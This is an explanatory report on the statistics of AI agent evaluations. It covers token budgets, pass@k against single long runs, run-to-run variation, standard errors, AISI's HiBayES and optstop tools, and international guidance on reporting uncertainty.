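Suppose one run with the full budget succeeds 60% of the time. Splitting that budget evenly across ten runs gives about a 40% chance of at least one success if each short run succeeds 5% of the time ($1-0.95^{10}$), and about an 89% chance if each succeeds 20% of the time ($1-0.8^{10}$). The two options are equal when each short run succeeds a little under 9% of the time.

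At the largest budgets, McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short runs did better on average on all five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Budget at which ten runs pulled ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5M–10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23M–30M |
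| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9M–10M |

Short runs are enough for a question that a model can answer in one reply. But a software task may need millions of tokens before the agent makes any useful progress, so splitting the token budget into ten runs that all stop earlier achieves nothing. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better on FrontierMath with one long run than with several shorter ones.

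The HealthBench gain may be partly an artefact of grading. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers. McFadyen and colleagues found that it scored 17.0% of the answers they checked much too high and 18.1% much too low, and they concluded that these errors cancel out. But pass@10 needs only one of the ten runs to pass, so one inflated score can create a success that low scores on other runs do not undo. The result for Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable, because the grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

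Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the successful run. This is easy when a run returns a CTF flag, but much harder when ten runs give different medical advice.

At still larger budgets, a long run may lose its advantage over repeated attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares agents at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens using Elo ratings, the chess rating system, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Making ten times as many independent attempts raises the rating by exactly 400 points, because the best attempt is ten times as likely to come from the larger batch. The agents kept improving throughout. But by the largest budgets, every system was gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens when the researchers pooled the benchmarks, so continuing a run no longer scaled better than making more attempts.

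### Why the average rises smoothly

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, explain the steady rise by looking at one task at a time. For a given task, successful runs tend to need similar numbers of tokens on a logarithmic scale. The chance of success therefore stays low, climbs quickly over a fairly narrow range of budgets and then levels off. This climb happens at different budgets for different tasks, so averaging many of these S-shaped curves can produce an almost straight line.

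If independent short runs each have the same small chance of success, raising the overall chance from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many runs. Jorgensen and colleagues found a narrower spread between those two levels within long runs, so they treat long runs and repeated short runs as distinct ways of spending tokens.

A statistical model of the curves could make evaluations cheaper. With it, the researchers could distinguish successive generations of models from 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens, whereas the full evaluation allowed 50 million tokens for each of five runs on 107 tasks. The cheaper method has an important gap, because new models solve new tasks that are hard to predict from earlier results, and those are often the tasks a safety tester most wants to know about.

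### Limits that create a false plateau

Extra tokens may still be useful when the curve is flat, because another limit may have stopped the agent first. If a run reaches a 50-turn limit after using 500,000 tokens, raising its token budget from 1 million to 10 million changes nothing. Published tests of SWE-Bench Pro limit agents to between 50 and 250 turns. TerminalBench limits their time instead, with a median of 15 minutes per task.

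Readers often can't check whether token budgets or repeated attempts affected a score. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources for these benchmarks and found that 69% gave no token budget, 77% no time limit and 93% no limit on turns. Nearly half did not say how many submissions an agent could make.

The study's rule for ending repetitive runs may have had a similar effect. When agents received no feedback, the rule ended every HealthBench run before the agent had used its 10 million tokens. The flat HealthBench curve therefore shows that models soon settled on an answer in this set-up. It is weak evidence about what they could do with 10 million tokens of productive work, perhaps in a different scaffold. The study tested only one scaffold.

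### How to report the budget

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets, so that readers can see whether performance was still rising. They want evaluators to state and justify their rules on submissions, feedback and the division of tokens between runs. To track progress over time, they recommend comparing models under the same rules and across a wide range of matched budgets.

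AISI says it now tests models at several token budgets and reports reach and reliability for each. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for an evaluation by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising.

Equal token budgets do not mean equal costs, since the price per token differs between models. METR's note mostly treats spending as money and compares several measures that account for it. A score at a fixed level of spending is adequate if the curve of score against spending is nearly flat by that point. A score at the plateau is more informative about a model's limits, but some curves have no plateau. Evaluators can instead report the spending needed to reach a chosen score, though this gives no number for a model that never reaches it.

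METR also describes an "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person given the same money. This measure suits tasks where agents and people both keep improving with more spending, but it requires testers to measure people at several budgets, and it has no finite value once agents outperform people at every budget.

Most of these measures require some very long runs. AISI has since reported that some frontier evaluations use hundreds of millions of tokens, and argues that evaluators therefore need methods that use resources more selectively.

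## Variation between repeated runs and what a report should state

Repeating an evaluation with the same model, scaffold, tools, tasks and token budget usually gives a slightly different score.

### Why identical set-ups give different results

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same prompt can produce different text even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token. This happens because model servers process many requests together on parallel hardware, and tiny rounding errors vary with how they do it. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one is picked.

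The agent's environment can also change. For example, a command may time out on a busy machine in one run and finish in the next.

Small differences matter more for agents than for single answers, because each step depends on everything before it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on the same software bug at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one agent planned to search for a particular class and the other planned to check the source code. The first agent searched a single file and later put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

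Repeated runs usually diverge almost immediately. For DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, the median point of divergence was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. These figures don't measure how much scores vary, because different routes affect the score only if some succeed and others fail.

### How large the variation is

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the variation between repeated runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. They tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, giving twelve set-ups. They ran each set-up for ten rounds, with one run per task in each round, for a total of 60,000 runs. Within a set-up, the best and worst rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between rounds ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

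| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Average score | Lowest and highest round |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8–32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2–21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4–26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8–25.2% |

Temperature 0 never reduced the standard deviation, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in the simpler scaffold. Evaluators who choose it to make results repeatable may therefore lower the score without reducing the variation between runs.

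Many published improvements are only two or three points and are based on one round per agent. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation, testers need about 9 rounds per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, and 36 for a 1-point difference.

Scores on smaller task sets vary more between runs. If results on AISI's 71 CTFs were as unpredictable per task as results on these software bugs, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would correspond to about 4 points on the 71 CTFs. This is a rough guide, since the study covered one kind of task and models well below today's best. Its scaffolds also kept the whole conversation, whereas AISI's longest tests condense it. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer runs to vary more, but they did not test this.

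AISI has published much less on the size of this variation. Its closest evidence is in *HiBayES*, for which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ran four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants, with up to about ten runs per task. On most tasks the agents either always succeeded or always failed, which the researchers describe as common in agent evaluations. They don't report how much the overall score varied between rounds.

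That pattern would make the score fairly steady, because a task that an agent always solves adds no variation. DeepSWE-preview was less consistent on SWE-Bench-Verified in the R2E-Gym scaffold. In five runs per task, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results were mixed on about 37%. The amount of variation depends on how many tasks are near the limit of what the model can do, so evaluators can't safely reuse an estimate from another benchmark or an older model.

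### Too few runs or too few tasks

A standard error estimates how far a measured score typically falls from the true one. For an agent evaluation, its size depends on whether the true score is for only the tasks in the evaluation or for all similar tasks.

Suppose a test has $n$ tasks with $k$ runs each, and the agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$. Let $M$ be the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is largest when the agent solves every task half the time and zero when each task's result is certain. If only these tasks matter, the standard error is

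$$\text{SE}_{\text{these tasks}} = \sqrt{\frac{M}{nk}}.$$

If the tasks are a random sample from a wider population, the score also depends on which tasks the testers happened to pick. Let $V$ be the variance of the success probabilities across that population. Then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{wider population}} = \sqrt{\frac{V}{n}+\frac{M}{nk}}.$$

More runs per task reduce only the term that contains $k$. If an agent attempts 70 tasks and solves half of them 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, then $M = 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Each probability is 0.4 away from the average of 0.5, so $V = 0.4^2 = 0.16$.

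| Standard error, in percentage points | One run per task | Five runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| For these 70 tasks | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| For the wider population | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Even unlimited runs on the same 70 tasks would leave an error of 4.8 points in the estimate for the wider population of tasks. Five runs per task make 350 runs. Using them on 350 different tasks instead would reduce the error to 2.7 points, but someone would have to build the extra tasks.

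NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is measured on a fixed test, from generalized accuracy, which extends to tasks outside the test, and lets evaluators choose the one that fits their question. Benchmark accuracy is enough to check whether a software update has changed an agent's score on the same test. A claim about a model's hacking ability covers tasks outside the test, so it needs the larger error estimate that comes with generalized accuracy. Even that estimate may be too small, because capture-the-flag tasks are not a random sample of all possible attacks, and tasks by the same author may resemble each other.

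*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that operate ordinary software. The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, repeatedly draws new samples from the existing results and measures how much the score varies. Resampling only individual runs greatly understates the uncertainty. The paper recommends resampling the tasks first, then the environment configurations, and then the runs.

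### HiBayES

HiBayES is AISI's statistical method and software for analysing evaluation results with several levels. Repeated runs belong to a task, tasks to a subdomain (such as one coding benchmark), and subdomains to a domain (such as coding). Each model has its own results at every level. Averaging the results into one number discards this structure.

The method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a range of plausible values chosen before the test, and updates it with the results. This produces a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data and the statistical model. In a simple case, with $p_j$ as the success rate in group $j$, the model is

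$$\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = d_j, \qquad d_j \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \sigma).$$

The groups share an average $\mu$, and $\sigma$ describes how much they differ. The software estimates both from the data. If the groups are similar, $\sigma$ is small and each estimate moves towards the shared average. A group with few results moves furthest. Statisticians call this partial pooling. It prevents two lucky successes on a rarely tested task from counting as strong evidence, though it can hide a task on which the model's performance really is unusual.

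Luettgau and colleagues used 11,650 agent runs on GAIA to test whether more reasoning effort improved performance. Their statistical model estimated each run's probability of success from the language model, the reasoning effort, the task's difficulty level and the task itself. Because many tasks had success rates near 0 or 1, they used a version that allows for such extremes. It predicted the data better than a version without this feature, and better than one that ignored reasoning effort. More effort improved o3-mini's performance at all three difficulty levels, and o1's on easy and medium tasks. For o1 on hard tasks, the interval for the effect included zero. The researchers concluded that effort was not effective there, but such an interval is also compatible with a small benefit.

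An interval is particularly useful near a capability threshold. Luettgau and colleagues point out that if the threshold is 25%, it makes little sense to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous. Suppose the estimate is 27%. With a standard error of 1.6 points, the probability that the true rate is above 25% is about 89%. With an error of 5.0 points, it is only about 66%. (Both figures assume a normal distribution and a prior that favours no particular value.)

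Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two models perform equally well if one model's interval lies inside the other's. This rule seems too generous, because with few runs an interval can be wide enough to contain the other even if the models differ. It is safer to decide in advance what size of difference would be too small to matter, and then check whether the interval for the difference between the models fits within that margin.

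The choice of statistical method can also matter greatly. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented in 2026, compares four methods. On an agent benchmark, hierarchical Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a bootstrap that accounts for groups. Stable estimates can still be wrong, since a strong prior also keeps them stable. In their analysis of their agent leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues attributed 1–11% of the variation to particular models suiting particular tasks when they used the Bayesian method, and 40–57% when they used a method with fewer assumptions. They advise evaluators to try several methods and, if these disagree, to conclude that the benchmark has too little data to answer the question.

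### optstop

HiBayES analyses results after a test, while AISI's optstop uses similar statistics during the test to determine when to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes how optstop works. The evaluator first divides the test into groups, each usually one model on one set of tasks, and puts the tasks in random order.

**The width rule.** As results come in, optstop calculates a credible interval from $\theta_L$ to $\theta_U$ for the success rate, with a probability of 97% by default. It stops when

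$$\theta_U-\theta_L < \delta.$$

A typical value for $\delta$ is 0.05, which means the estimate is within about 2.5 percentage points either way. One threshold determines when to stop repeating a single task, and another determines when to end the whole group. For pass/fail tests, the group's interval describes the average over the tasks in the group and doesn't measure the error for a wider population of tasks. In simulations of pass/fail results, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

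Some intervals would need an impractical number of runs to become that narrow. Under its stabilisation rule, optstop therefore fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths, and stops if the line is nearly flat and the widths aren't starting to fall faster. Intervals generally shrink more slowly as runs accumulate, so a flat line mostly means that narrowing the interval further would take many more runs. The result can still be quite uncertain. AISI's *Optimal stopping* overstates this by describing it as the point where more data would add no information.

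A long series of failures can produce a narrow interval around zero even though the model would occasionally succeed. As a safeguard, when the estimated success rate for a task or group is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before applying the width rule and requires a flatter line for the stabilisation rule. With $\delta = 0.05$, the actual interval must then be narrower than one percentage point.

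This protects groups in which the model almost never succeeds. It offers less protection when a group contains many easy tasks and one dangerous task that the model solves once in fifty runs. The group's average is then well above 1%, so optstop may end the whole group before the model solves the dangerous task. Evaluators can reduce this risk by putting the hardest or most dangerous tasks in a separate group.

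Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 2,000 planned trials (about 200 questions or prompts, ten times each). He ran every trial and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have removed between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale, and by 2.2 at most. For the nine settings combined, the effect of stopping early was well within a margin of 2 points either way, although three settings lacked enough evidence to show this individually.

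None of the nine evaluations used agent tasks. Three were pass/fail tests in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and the other six graded writing. The pass/fail results are the most relevant to CTFs. In those tests, optstop saved 59–84% of trials but still needed roughly 320 to 820. Agent evaluations often have no more runs than that in total. In the 70-task example, the simple formula puts the 97% interval below 5 points only after about 680 runs, or nearly ten per task. A tester who had planned ten runs per task would save about 3% of them. With five runs per task, the interval would still be about 7 points wide, so the width rule would never stop the group early.

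Savings would be larger if agents always solved or always failed most of the tasks, as on GAIA, or if the tester accepted a wider interval. AISI says smaller designs may save fewer runs, but that cutting even a few is worthwhile when each one is long and expensive. optstop skips whole runs but doesn't shorten them. According to AISI's *Early Stopping* documentation, Inspect determines whether to skip a run before it begins, so testers who start all their long runs at once have little left to cancel.

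Stopping early also leaves tasks with different numbers of runs, and may leave some with none. This is a problem for results based on pass@k, such as AISI's share of CTFs solved at least once in ten runs, because a task stopped after three failures might have been solved in the other seven runs. Pilditch addresses this with the safeguard near zero, which also delays stopping for a single task that the model has always failed so far. The safeguard doesn't prevent the problem if the average for the task's group is well above 1% and optstop ends the whole group. Evaluators who report pass@k can avoid the problem with optstop's shadow mode, which completes the full test and only reports what stopping early would have saved.

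### What the international network says about reporting

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes nine countries and the European Union, and the UK coordinates it in 2026. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February, lists what the members agreed. Reports should state the evaluation's purpose and explain its methods and choices well enough for others to repeat it, at least in principle. They should also include uncertainty estimates and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. Members also want evaluators to check the quality of their results even when resources are limited, for example by reading transcripts.

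Open questions include how flexible a report template should be, what evaluators should keep secret, what to prioritise when money is short, and how to test whole AI systems instead of models alone.

In July the NAAIMES network completed its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network asks evaluators to run each test item several times, record the number of runs, and report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. It also asks them to keep full logs and record the model's version and provider, the exact version of the evaluation code, and how they combined repeated results into one score. The network sets no minimum number of runs and excludes agent evaluations from the guidance's scope, though it says that many of the practices apply to them.

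AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduces posts by individual members on three of the questions from February. France's institute suggests starting with quick tests and working out which results would change a decision. Singapore's post covers testing whole systems. The Canadian institute, in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, wants almost every evaluation to include a confidence interval for the model's score on similar questions outside the test. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival's score of 87 is weak evidence that the rival is better. The institute would withhold dangerous material and also keep back some of the other test questions so that developers can't train models on them, though it leaves open how many. When evaluators withhold a dangerous dataset,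 it wants them to describe how they built and checked it. These are members' proposals, and the network has not yet agreed on a common template. It plans to give particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

AISI already goes further than this in its work on agents. It reviews transcripts by hand, tests at several token budgets and releases its statistical software. Its cyber tasks are private, so outsiders can repeat the analysis more easily than the test. However, the sample tasks it published are close to what the Canadian institute recommends.

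For the 70-task example, a useful report would give the score as 50%, from five runs per task, with a standard error of 1.6 points for these specific tasks and 5.0 points when generalizing to similar ones. It would publish the results for each task, so readers could see that the agent was good at half of them and poor at the rest. If the testers had used optstop, the report would also give the number of runs for each task and the rule that ended each group.
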